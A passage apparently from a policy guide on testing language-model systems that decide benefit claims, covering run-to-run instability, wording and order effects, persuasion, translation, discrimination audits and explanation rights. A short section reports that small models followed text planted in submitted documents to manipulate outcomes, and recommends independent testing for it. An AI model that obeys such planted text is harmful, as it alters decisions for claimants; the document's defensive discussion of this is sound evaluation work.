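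Besides the flip rate, the agency can use the results to calculate the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of cases that the system gets right in every run and every variant.

The gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy can be wide. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, on 30 questions about contracts, setting up each request in four ways and repeating each version three times. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 83% across set-ups, but the model answered only 16 of the 30 questions (53%) correctly all twelve times. Its answers never varied when the request stayed the same, so a test that only repeated requests would have produced a flip rate of zero.

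### Repeated runs

The invented agency runs its 400 reference cases ten times each. In 370 cases all ten outcomes agree, and in 30 they don't. That is a flip rate of 7.5%, so about 3,750 of the agency's 50,000 claimants a year would have a claim whose outcome depends on the run. (The 95% interval is 5.3% to 10.5%, or roughly 2,650 to 5,250 people.)

Suppose the system is right in nine out of ten runs on 20 of the mixed cases, in five out of ten runs on the other ten mixed cases, and in no runs on five of the unanimous cases. Its average error rate is 3%, half the officers' 6%, but its worst-case accuracy is 365 out of 400, or 91%.

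If the agency ran every claim a second time, about 1,200 claimants would get a different answer, not all 3,750, because two runs picked at random from the ten disagree in 2.4% of cases on average. The agency should report both figures and the number of runs, because more runs uncover more unstable cases. A claim that the system refuses in 95% of runs will still look stable in 60% of ten-run tests.

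Models change their answers much more often on legal questions that divide judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 American appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times, with identical text and the temperature set to 0. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so an agency can't assume that another agency's list of difficult claims applies to its own system.

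A legal expert then read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to catch unstable outcomes, because an official who reads one competent analysis cannot tell that the next run would have produced an equally competent one for the other side.

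Those models date from 2024, and most benefit claims are easier than a split appeal. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups of more recent models on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When the models received only the facts and the legal issue, the share of runs that gave a model's more common answer for the case ranged from 71% to 97%. Newer models can therefore still be unstable, and the choice of model matters a great deal.

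Some agencies will want a model to rank people instead of deciding claims one by one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this on real intake questionnaires from homelessness services in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They kept the data on their own computers, which limited them to two small models. Each model compared pairs of households and chose the one in greater need, and an algorithm turned the choices into a complete ranking. They did this twice with each model and measured how similar the two rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

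| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one run's list could easily have been in the middle of the other's. Each run compared a new random 40% of the pairs, which may explain part of the difference, but the algorithm should need far fewer comparisons to produce a reliable ranking. The answers that most influenced the rankings also changed from run to run, and people had left some of them blank.

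Pokharel and colleagues ran a separate test on ten pairs of households, mostly with larger models. They repeated each comparison ten times and found the choices consistent. Consistent choices between pairs do not guarantee a stable ranking, so an agency that wants a ranking has to test the whole ranking.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

A supplier that says it has turned the randomness off probably means that it has set the temperature to 0, which doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a small early difference can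 lead to a different text.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4.6 and 4.6. If it adds from left to right, it rounds the total back to 1,230 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 9.2 and then 1,239.2, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's answer depends on billions of such sums. Besides the load on the server, the type and number of chips can affect the result, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A supplier could therefore alter some outcomes by moving the same model to new machines.

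Engineers can remove the effect of server load. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on load, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds, against 26 for the standard software. An agency that runs a model on its own servers could accept that delay, but one that uses a supplier's shared service can only ask the supplier to make the change. Anthropic's recent models accept only the default temperature, and temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the older ones, according to the company's *Migration guide*.

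*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists parts of the system besides the model that can also differ between runs, such as retrieved documents, database entries and the software that assembles the prompt. Fixing the seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable, controls none of these. To repeat a decision exactly, the agency must have saved everything the model received.

Exact repeatability helps auditors, but it helps claimants less, because no two of them send identical files. An outcome that depends on whether the care worker wrote "reported" or "raised" is arbitrary, even if the system produces it every time it is given the same file.

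### Rewording and reordering

The tester should vary both the claimant's words and the agency's instruction. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on the ordinary meaning of words, which courts use to interpret statutes. It used 138 scenarios, each phrased in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one phrasing produced a different judgement from the others. The paper warns that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want.

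The problem also appears in decisions on complete cases, although a benefits system should do better than models asked what a word means, because those questions are unusually open. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested small open models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording the question changed between 14% and 23% of the verdicts, although the law and the facts stayed the same. An agency should finalize its instruction before the final test and record the date. It should also test several equivalent versions, because if decisions often change between them, the outcome of a claim depends on how the drafter phrased the instruction.

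The order of the parties can matter even more. Suttle and Lillis swapped it in cases with an argument for each side, which reversed the outcome in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Of the 20 set-ups, three consistently favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second. The other 12 showed no clear bias towards either position, but their outcomes still changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first party 51% of the time, so an auditor who checked only for a bias towards one position would have found nothing wrong.

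The agency should shuffle the documents in each file and swap the options in its instruction, so that "grant or refuse" becomes "refuse or grant". Some outcomes will vary by chance even when the input is identical, so the tester has to run both versions of a file several times. If the original leads to refusal in one run out of ten and the reordered file in eight, the order probably matters, but a difference between one and two may be due to chance.

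### Irrelevant detail, length and polish

Chun and Elkins found that emotional appeals had an effect on models about a hundred times smaller than the biases found in people in similar situations. In a small additional test, more manipulative stories written by a language model made no meaningful difference.

Better arguments do affect the outcome when the law leaves room for judgement. For their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis had four models write 1,200 arguments for the two sides of their 15 appeals. They then gave each judging model one argument per side, always written by different models. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would have won half the time. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judging model, and the strongest beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time.

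Some of this influence is legitimate, since a fair decision-maker has to be open to persuasion, and a better argument may contain a better legal point. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate content from style, but it does show that models respond differently to the number of arguments. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer, while all four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more, and a claimant can't know which kind of model will assess her statement.

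GPT-5 nano on its lowest setting was the hardest set-up to sway, but it also changed its answer in 58% of trials when the parties swapped places, more often than a coin toss would. It probably resisted good advocacy because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. Without the directional half of the test, an agency might have picked it as the most impartial.

Many benefit claims contain only one side's argument, because the employer never replies. Suttle and Lillis tested a similar situation by having a model decide on the facts alone, then giving it the same facts with an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% to 11% of these trials, and Qwen3-32B in 81% to 93%. An agency that uses a model as easily swayed as Qwen3-32B would reward claimants who can afford a lawyer or have a good chatbot.

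To measure this on its own claims, the agency can have someone rewrite 100 statements in two ways, once as a lawyer would and once in short, misspelt sentences, without adding or removing a fact or a legal point. It should look at individual outcomes as well as the overall share of grants. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in a patient's gender or in writing style swayed models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts, and that average treatment rates did not reveal the inconsistency. (Changes of name, sex or origin need tests of their own.)

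### Translation and scan errors

A translation can lose a fact that decides the claim. If "I was let go" becomes "I left", a dismissal turns into a resignation and the claimant has to prove good cause. The agency should have a qualified translator translate a set of reference cases into the minority language. It should then run the translated cases through the whole system, including any machine translation. The outcomes should match those of the originals. Some of the cases should depend on a small word such as "not" or "until", because a translation can drop one and still read well.

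For scans, the tester prints real forms, photographs them with a phone and submits the photographs. If officials can read the image, the outcome should stay the same. If a smudge covers the digit that decides whether the claimant earned enough, the system should defer and ask for a better copy. The agency should also check the figures the system extracted. A system that reads €5,400 as €54,000 will still grant the claim, so a tester who looks only at the outcome will miss the error.

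### A new version of the model

A new model can change many outcomes without changing the error rate, just as a second run can. If the old and new versions each get 12 of the agency's 400 cases wrong, and none of those cases overlap, 24 outcomes have changed, or the equivalent of 3,000 claimants a year. The agency should compare the versions case by case, repeat the invariance and directional tests, and have an official read every changed outcome.

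A new model version may respond differently to the same instruction even if it makes fewer mistakes. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor. If an agency's prompt defined good cause too narrowly, the older model might still have accepted valid claims that the newer one refused. The guide also recommends that customers run new tests on their own cases when choosing how much effort Claude Opus 5 puts into an answer.

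The agency can't always postpone the change. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro while Suttle and Lillis were still working on their study, so they had to use its successor for the later experiments and run the original prompts again to get a valid comparison. An agency in the same position needs its test cases ready before the old model disappears. (When to retest after an update is a question for monitoring.)

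### Text aimed at the model

Claimants, employers or their advisers may submit documents containing text meant to influence the model rather than inform the official. The small models in *Cited but Not Consulted* followed such text in most cases, regardless of the facts.

The agency should ask for the results of an independent test on the kinds of document it receives, including how many files had their outcome changed by text meant to manipulate the system and how many of the files the system flagged for an official. No changed outcome is acceptable. The agency also needs the share of ordinary files that the system flagged by mistake, because a system that flags everything would pass the rest of the test. Unlike a perfect result on randomly chosen claims, a perfect result on this test doesn't guarantee a low rate of changed outcomes in use, because people who want to manipulate the system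 will keep looking for something the testers missed.

### Majority votes, stricter prompts and rules in code

Running each claim several times and taking the majority outcome makes decisions more consistent, but it works well only for claims that are already nearly stable. If the system refuses a claim in 90% of runs, two identical claims will get different outcomes 18% of the time, and a vote of five runs cuts this to about 2%. For a claim that it refuses in 60% of runs, the same vote only reduces the figure from 48% to 43%. If that claim should have succeeded, voting also raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 60% to 68%.

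The runs are more useful for identifying claims that need human review. The agency can send every claim with mixed outcomes to an official, ideally without a recommendation, since the system does not give a consistent one. In the worked example, this means about 3,750 claims a year. This would miss the five cases in 400 that the system got wrong in all ten runs, which correspond to 625 claimants. It would also miss claims whose outcomes are stable when repeated but change with order or wording, unless the runs vary order and wording too.

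Stricter prompts are easy to write and can help with a specific fault. But a prompt that corrects one behaviour may disrupt another, as Afane and colleagues found when GPT-5.2 began to withhold decisions on complete files. Telling a model to ignore the order of the documents doesn't ensure that it will, so the agency has to run the tests again after each change. A prompt can also go out of date. Anthropic advises customers who move to Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions to double-check the work, because the new model already does this and the instructions make it check too much.

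The most promising remedy is to put the rules in ordinary code and use the model only to extract facts from the file. The same facts then always lead to the same outcome, and an official can compare each extracted fact with the document it came from. The extraction itself can still be unstable. If a claim depends on eight facts, the model extracts each one correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all eight will be right in only 92% of claims. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* also shows, using questions about contracts, that a model can read the same document differently when the request changes.

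Code also can't decide whether a night shift was so badly staffed that a reasonable person would have left. If the agency asks the model to extract "good cause: yes or no", the model is still making that decision, but in a step that looks clerical. It is more sensible for the model to find what the care worker wrote about staffing and her complaints, for an official to judge whether it amounts to good cause, and for the program to do the rest.

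### Officials are inconsistent too

A supporter of automation can fairly object that claimants already depend on luck. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. They heard different cases, but it is hard to believe the cases differed enough to explain that gap.

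Legal training doesn't remove such differences. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that the official vulnerability scores were almost useless for predicting which families and young people received intensive help. Caseworkers' discretion may explain some of that, although who received this help also depended on which housing was free. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose between homeless households, some favouring the one at greater risk of becoming homeless again and others the one at lower risk.

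Because of this objection, an agency should not demand perfect stability from a model. It should measure the consistency of the model and its officials in the same way. In the earlier example, two officials independently labelled 200 files and disagreed on 20, or 10%. The comparable figure for the system is the 2.4% of cases in which two runs disagree, not the 7.5% flip rate, because ten officials would also be unanimous less often than two. Two runs of the invented system therefore disagree about a quarter as often as two officials. The system could still lose that advantage on reworded or reordered files, so the officials should label some of those as well.

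Disagreement between two runs is different in kind, though, from disagreement between two officials, who can usually explain what weighed with them and whose reasoning a claimant can challenge. Nothing about the claim explains why this claimant was refused when the runs disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who was permanently removed from the bench for tossing a coin to resolve a custody dispute. The coin may have been no less accurate than a hesitant judge, but parents are entitled to a decision made for a reason.

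The agency should therefore require that, across all the invariance tests, two versions of the same claim get different outcomes less often than two officials disagree about the same file. It should also require an official to decide a real claim from the file whenever the agency sees that the outcome changes from one run of the model to another.

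## Testing for equal treatment

A system can give the same outcome in every run and still treat some groups worse than others. The law distinguishes two ways this can happen. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. An agency that refuses Fatima a benefit it would have granted Anna on the same facts discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination arises when a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, an agency that accepts claims only by telephone disadvantages deaf people.

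Direct and indirect discrimination need different tests. To find direct discrimination, a tester changes only the name, sex, origin or language in a file and compares the outcomes. That test would not reveal the problem telephone claims pose for deaf people, because a deaf person's file, once it exists, looks like anyone else's. To find indirect discrimination, the agency has to compare the system's error rates for real people in each group.

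### Changing only the name, sex or origin

The tester makes several versions of each reference case that differ only in the characteristic being tested and in whatever must change with it, such as pronouns. Every case has to appear in every version. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) almost drew a false conclusion from a side test on job applications because the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. The gap between the two sets of names was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but only about 0.01 when they appeared on the same applications.

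When the invented agency's system processes the same 400 files twice, about ten outcomes differ. Suppose the agency replaces majority names with minority names in its 400 reference cases and ten outcomes change, six to the minority claimant's disadvantage and four to their advantage. Chance alone would produce about the same result. If all ten changes had disadvantaged the minority claimant, the flip rate would be the same, but the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be only 2 ÷ 2^10, or 0.2%. The agency therefore has to count the direction of the changes as well as their number. It should also run both versions of each changed file another twenty times to check whether the name affected the outcome, because refusing even one person on account of her name is unlawful.

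The test files should look like ordinary claims, since models may behave differently when a comparison is obvious. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When their content differed too, it did so in 2% of the comparisons involving race, and the average gap between White claimants and others rose from $36 to $121.

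Lukk suspects that the models recognised the obvious comparisons as tests, but an equal split is also the right answer to identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran found that five newer models ranked applications equally even when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what these comparisons were for, the models called them bias tests 89% of the time. An agency whose system decides one claim at a time can make its test less obvious by submitting the versions of a claim separately, among ordinary files.

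The agency should also check that its test can detect discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data. Their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from chance. The agency could have someone secretly change a few approvals to refusals in the results for minority names and see whether the analyst notices.

Sometimes changing a person's group should change the outcome. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) includes questions about which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum because of persecution in a given country, and a system that ignored religion could not answer them. Likewise, pregnancy should affect the outcome if it made the care worker's understaffed night shift dangerous for her. A legal officer should mark such cases before the test, so that nobody counts a justified difference as discrimination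 or treats identical outcomes as fair when they should have differed.

### What recent experiments found

Names appear to have a small effect on current models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. A gap of 0.5 points, the unfavourable end of that interval, would affect about a dozen of the invented agency's 2,500 minority-language claimants a year. When the models ranked applicants, being first on the list helped at least as much as belonging to any group, although the data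 were insufficient to establish that it helped more.

Earlier audits of older models contradicted one another, and studies of GPT-3.5 alone found discrimination both for and against women and minorities. Lukk attributes much of this disagreement to the format of the question. The 14 models he tested gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale when rating requests one at a time, but placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in the three areas they studied. An agency should test its system in the format it will use, and test again if the system moves from deciding claims to ranking them.

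Claimants' explanations of their hardship affected the amounts Lukk's models awarded far more than their names did. People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people whose hardship had a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. A benefits system with the same tendency might penalise the care worker for choosing to leave, even though the legal test is whether she had a good reason. It might also penalise claimants who mention an addiction that has no bearing on their claim. The agency should vary such details too, because a test that changes only names would miss their effect.

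Several experiments from 2025 are closer to public administration but used older models. For *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with UWV, the Dutch employment and social security agency. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o yes-or-no requests about topics including visas, housing and welfare. In Dutch, GPT-4o gave "yes" a probability of about 88% on a typical request from a 65-year-old European-American man. The probability rose to 90% when he was described as Moroccan and 92% when he was described as African-American. When only his name indicated his origin, the increase was less than half a percentage point in both cases. GPT-4o also favoured younger people, which a test that concentrates on ethnicity can easily miss. The most effective instruction to ignore demographics reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by only 27% on average.

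An agency that tests for equal treatment by swapping names should also vary stated origin, place of birth and typical ways of writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals of the same group in 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. The same paper cites evidence that a person's group can still be inferred from the prose of a résumé after identifying details are removed, so an agency can't assume that deleting the name makes a file neutral.

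Asking a model whether it discriminates cannot replace testing its decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), the GPT models generated statements that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but their choices between applicants slightly favoured women.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases and changed one detail at a time, like the defendant's sex or the judge's age. The sentence changed in over 15% of cases on average, and 14 of 15 models showed more statistically significant biases than chance would explain. A benefits agency should not expect a figure that high, because a sentence in months changes more easily than a yes-or-no decision, some of the changes may have been random, and most of the models were small or medium-sized. But the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones were also more biased,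 which suggests that they had learned the courts' prejudices. An agency that gives its system past decisions as examples runs the same risk.

Discrimination can also enter through a summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 real care records from a London council, changed the sex of the person in each, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". An official who read only the summaries might well conclude that he needed more care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes. Both models date from 2024, so their individual results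 are less useful to an agency than the contrast between them, which shows that a good result for one product is not evidence about another.

### A system that passes one test and fails the other

The hypothetical agency's system passes the name test, with its ten changed outcomes split six to four. It also passes the translation test on 100 reference cases. The agency then checks the real files it sampled earlier, 380 in the majority language and 300 in the minority language, and counts the two kinds of error separately. In both groups, 80% of claimants are entitled to benefit.

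| | Majority language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled claimants wrongly refused | 6 of 304 (2.0%) | 26 of 240 (10.8%) |
| Other claimants wrongly granted benefit | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |

The system wrongly refuses entitled minority-language claimants more than five times as often as other entitled claimants. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

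An official who reads the 26 files finds the reason: the translator wrote in the standard language, but real claimants write as they speak, abbreviate and mix in words from the majority language. The care worker uses a local expression for "I warned the manager", which the system interprets as "I talked to the manager", so it misses her complaint. Missing a fact in this way often leads to a wrongful refusal but seldom to a wrongful grant, which is why the wrongful grants are almost equal.

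About 2,000 of the 2,500 minority-language claimants are entitled to benefit each year. The system would wrongly refuse about 217 of them, compared with about 40 if it read their statements as well as everyone else's. Across all claimants, it would wrongly refuse only 2.4% of those entitled, less than half the officers' 5%. If the officers' rate is also 5% for minority-language claimants, the system would reduce wrongful refusals for most claimants but increase them for this group.

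The agency would struggle to justify that as proportionate, because the obvious alternative is to give these claims to officials who read the language. It must then employ enough of them, because minority-language claimants would still be disadvantaged if they waited six weeks while everyone else waited two days.

Before letting a corrected system handle these claims, the agency should require evidence that the system does better than its officers in this group. The system would meet this standard if it wrongly refused at most five of 240 new files from entitled claimants, which would put the upper end of the interval just below 5%. A system that wrongly refuses 1% of entitled claimants would pass about 96% of the time.

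### Equal error rates and equal approval rates

Many people would expect a fair system to approve the same share of claims in every group. This can conflict with making the same share of mistakes in every group. If e is the share of a group that is entitled to benefit, r the share of entitled people whom the system wrongly refuses, and g the share of the others to whom it wrongly grants benefit, then

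approval rate = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)g

Suppose a system wrongly refuses a share r of entitled applicants and wrongly approves a share g of the others, and that r and g are the same for two groups. If the shares of applicants who are entitled in the two groups are e₁ and e₂, the groups' approval rates differ by (e₁ − e₂)(1 − r − g). For any system that is better than guessing, r + g is less than 1, so the approval rates are equal only if both groups have the same share of entitled applicants.

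Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women are entitled, because more women work part-time and fall below the earnings minimum. With r at 2% and g at 10% for both, the system approves 80.4% of men's claims and 62.8% of women's. Even if the agency approved every woman who is entitled, it could raise the women's rate to 80.4% only by also approving more than half of those who are not, which it has no power to do.

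For claims with a legally correct outcome, the agency should therefore compare error rates. A gap in approval rates is still worth investigating, because error rates may not reveal its cause. The minimum earnings rule may discriminate against women, which only a court or parliament can correct. The officials who labelled the reference cases may also share a prejudice, which the system could copy without any recorded error.

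Amsterdam faced this conflict with Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for investigation. It was a statistical model and not a language model. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which explicitly referred to sex or ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

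| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants whom the system flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two rows suggest discrimination against non-Dutch applicants, but the third suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. All three describe the same decisions, but they differ because about 60% of applications from non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of those from Dutch applicants. Those labels came from past investigations and may have reflected the investigators' own prejudices.

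Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is true in that no imperfect system can equalise all three measures when the groups differ. But a more accurate system can reduce both kinds of error gap at once, so an agency should not use the trade-off to excuse a large gap.

The system wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 17.7% of all others, and the city chose to equalise these shares. After the city adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in tests, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In a pilot on live applications from June to August 2023, the system was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably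 better at finding problems, and the city shelved it that November.

Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm disadvantaged people with limited Dutch, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) recounts, and the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test for such effects. Amsterdam checked more carefully than most, and its experience shows that correcting a system for one group can harm another. The agency therefore has to repeat the comparison for every group, on new cases, after each correction.

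### What courts and auditors have demanded

In the leading British case on face recognition, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 sets out this duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

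The judges objected that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. They did not find that it was biased. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal considered the refusal understandable but held that the police still had to fulfil their own duty, which they could not delegate. A body that lacks the relevant information has to obtain it. The Law Gazette reported that the police were in breach both before and while they used the technology.

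The barrister Goudie (2020) points out in *PSED* that the equality duty concerns the process, not the outcome. A British agency that never checked its language model for fairness could therefore breach the duty even if the model were perfectly fair. Other countries' laws differ, but the reasoning applies to any agency that relies on a supplier's assurance of fairness.

An agency that obtains test results has to read them critically. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a system that will use face recognition to verify people's identity before they use government services online. The supplier had tested it on 214 people in 2022, and in its own report described the group as "too small" and not diverse enough. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fakes covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry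 did not challenge these weaknesses, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

Under the formula for error-free tests, the system's true error rate could be as high as 1.4% even if it had recognised all 214 people. For a group that made up a tenth of the sample, about 21 people, the rate could be as high as 13%, and for a group of five, 45%. Showing an error rate below 1% in each of eight groups would take at least 299 people per group, or 2,392 in total, without a single mistake. An agency buying a language model should ask how many test cases came from each group, since the total doesn't show whether some groups had only five.

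### Testing without data on ethnicity or health

Agencies usually know a claimant's sex, age, nationality and language, so they can use the data they already hold to compare error rates across these groups. Many do not record ethnicity, and they know about a claimant's health only if it is relevant to the claim. The GDPR also restricts the use of both because they are sensitive data. An agency can therefore easily test a model with invented names but may be unable to tell whether it wrongly refuses people from an ethnic minority more often than others.

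Article 4a of the amended AI Act removes part of the legal obstacle to bias testing by permitting the use of sensitive data under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new one also covers AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The safeguards Orrick lists include pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The GDPR otherwise continues to apply, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act. An administration that is permitted to use sensitive data for testing may still not have the data it needs.

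An agency can get the data by asking a random sample of past claimants to state their ethnicity or disability voluntarily. The officials who decide claims should not see the answers. Claimants who were refused may be less willing to reply, so the agency should compare their response rate with that of claimants who were granted benefits.

Another option is to leave the data with the body that already holds them, such as a statistics office, and have it return only totals for each group. Amsterdam did something similar for Lighthouse Reports by running the journalists' analysis on its own computers. The journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so an agency that uses this method should save the exact data and code.

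Guessing ethnicity from names is cheaper but less reliable. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 10% of entitled minority claimants and 2% of entitled majority claimants. If 30% of the people the agency classes as minority actually belong to the majority, and 2% of those it classes as majority belong to the minority, the measured rates are 7.6% and 2.2%. The gap appears to be 5.4 points when it is actually 8. A language model used to guess ethnicity may also refuse to classify some names, and *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines the bias that can result when such refusals follow a pattern. The guesses are probably sensitive data themselves, so the agency needs a legal basis for making them.

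For some small groups, none of these methods will produce enough cases. The agency should then record in its evidence file that it could not test for indirect discrimination against them, because an auditor could otherwise mistake the missing result for a finding of no discrimination.

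## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A refusal can be legally correct, stable across runs and fair between groups, even if the letter explaining it gives a reason that had no influence on the decision. The tests so far would not reveal this, because they compare outcomes. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* explains that EU law requires reasons so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. A false reason defeats both purposes. A claimant whose letter says that she complained to her employer too late will look for proof of an earlier complaint. If the agency's system refused her for something else, that proof may not help her, and a court would be reviewing a ground that played no part in the refusal.

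### What a claimant is entitled to know

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and it sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by indicating very good credit.

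In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles a person in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", not just a plausible account of how such a system might have decided. If the national court confirmed the contradiction, the credit agency would also have to explain it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system, so neither a formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The judges suggested that telling the woman how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

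This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including scores and recommendations on which the final decision draws strongly. Where an official really makes the decision, the AI Act provides a different right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person demand an explanation if an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". The care worker could learn, for example, that a model had proposed the refusal and which facts counted against her.

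Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion piece published before the Act was adopted therefore questioned how much the article adds to the GDPR, but concluded that it could still be useful. It probably helps claimants most where an official reviewed the output properly, since the GDPR right does not cover those cases. Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be true. However, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, and a made-up ground would not do that.

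It is unclear whether agencies must comply with Article 86 yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that define which benefits systems are high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so an agency could argue that nobody can invoke the article before then. The agency would gain little from this argument, because administrative law already requires it to give reasons.

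### Why a fluent reason may be false

If a letter begins "We refuse your claim because", a language model continues with reasons that suit a refusal, but these need not be the ones that made refusal more likely. An agency can instruct the model to write the reasons before the outcome so that they can influence it, but another detail in the file may still influence the outcome more.

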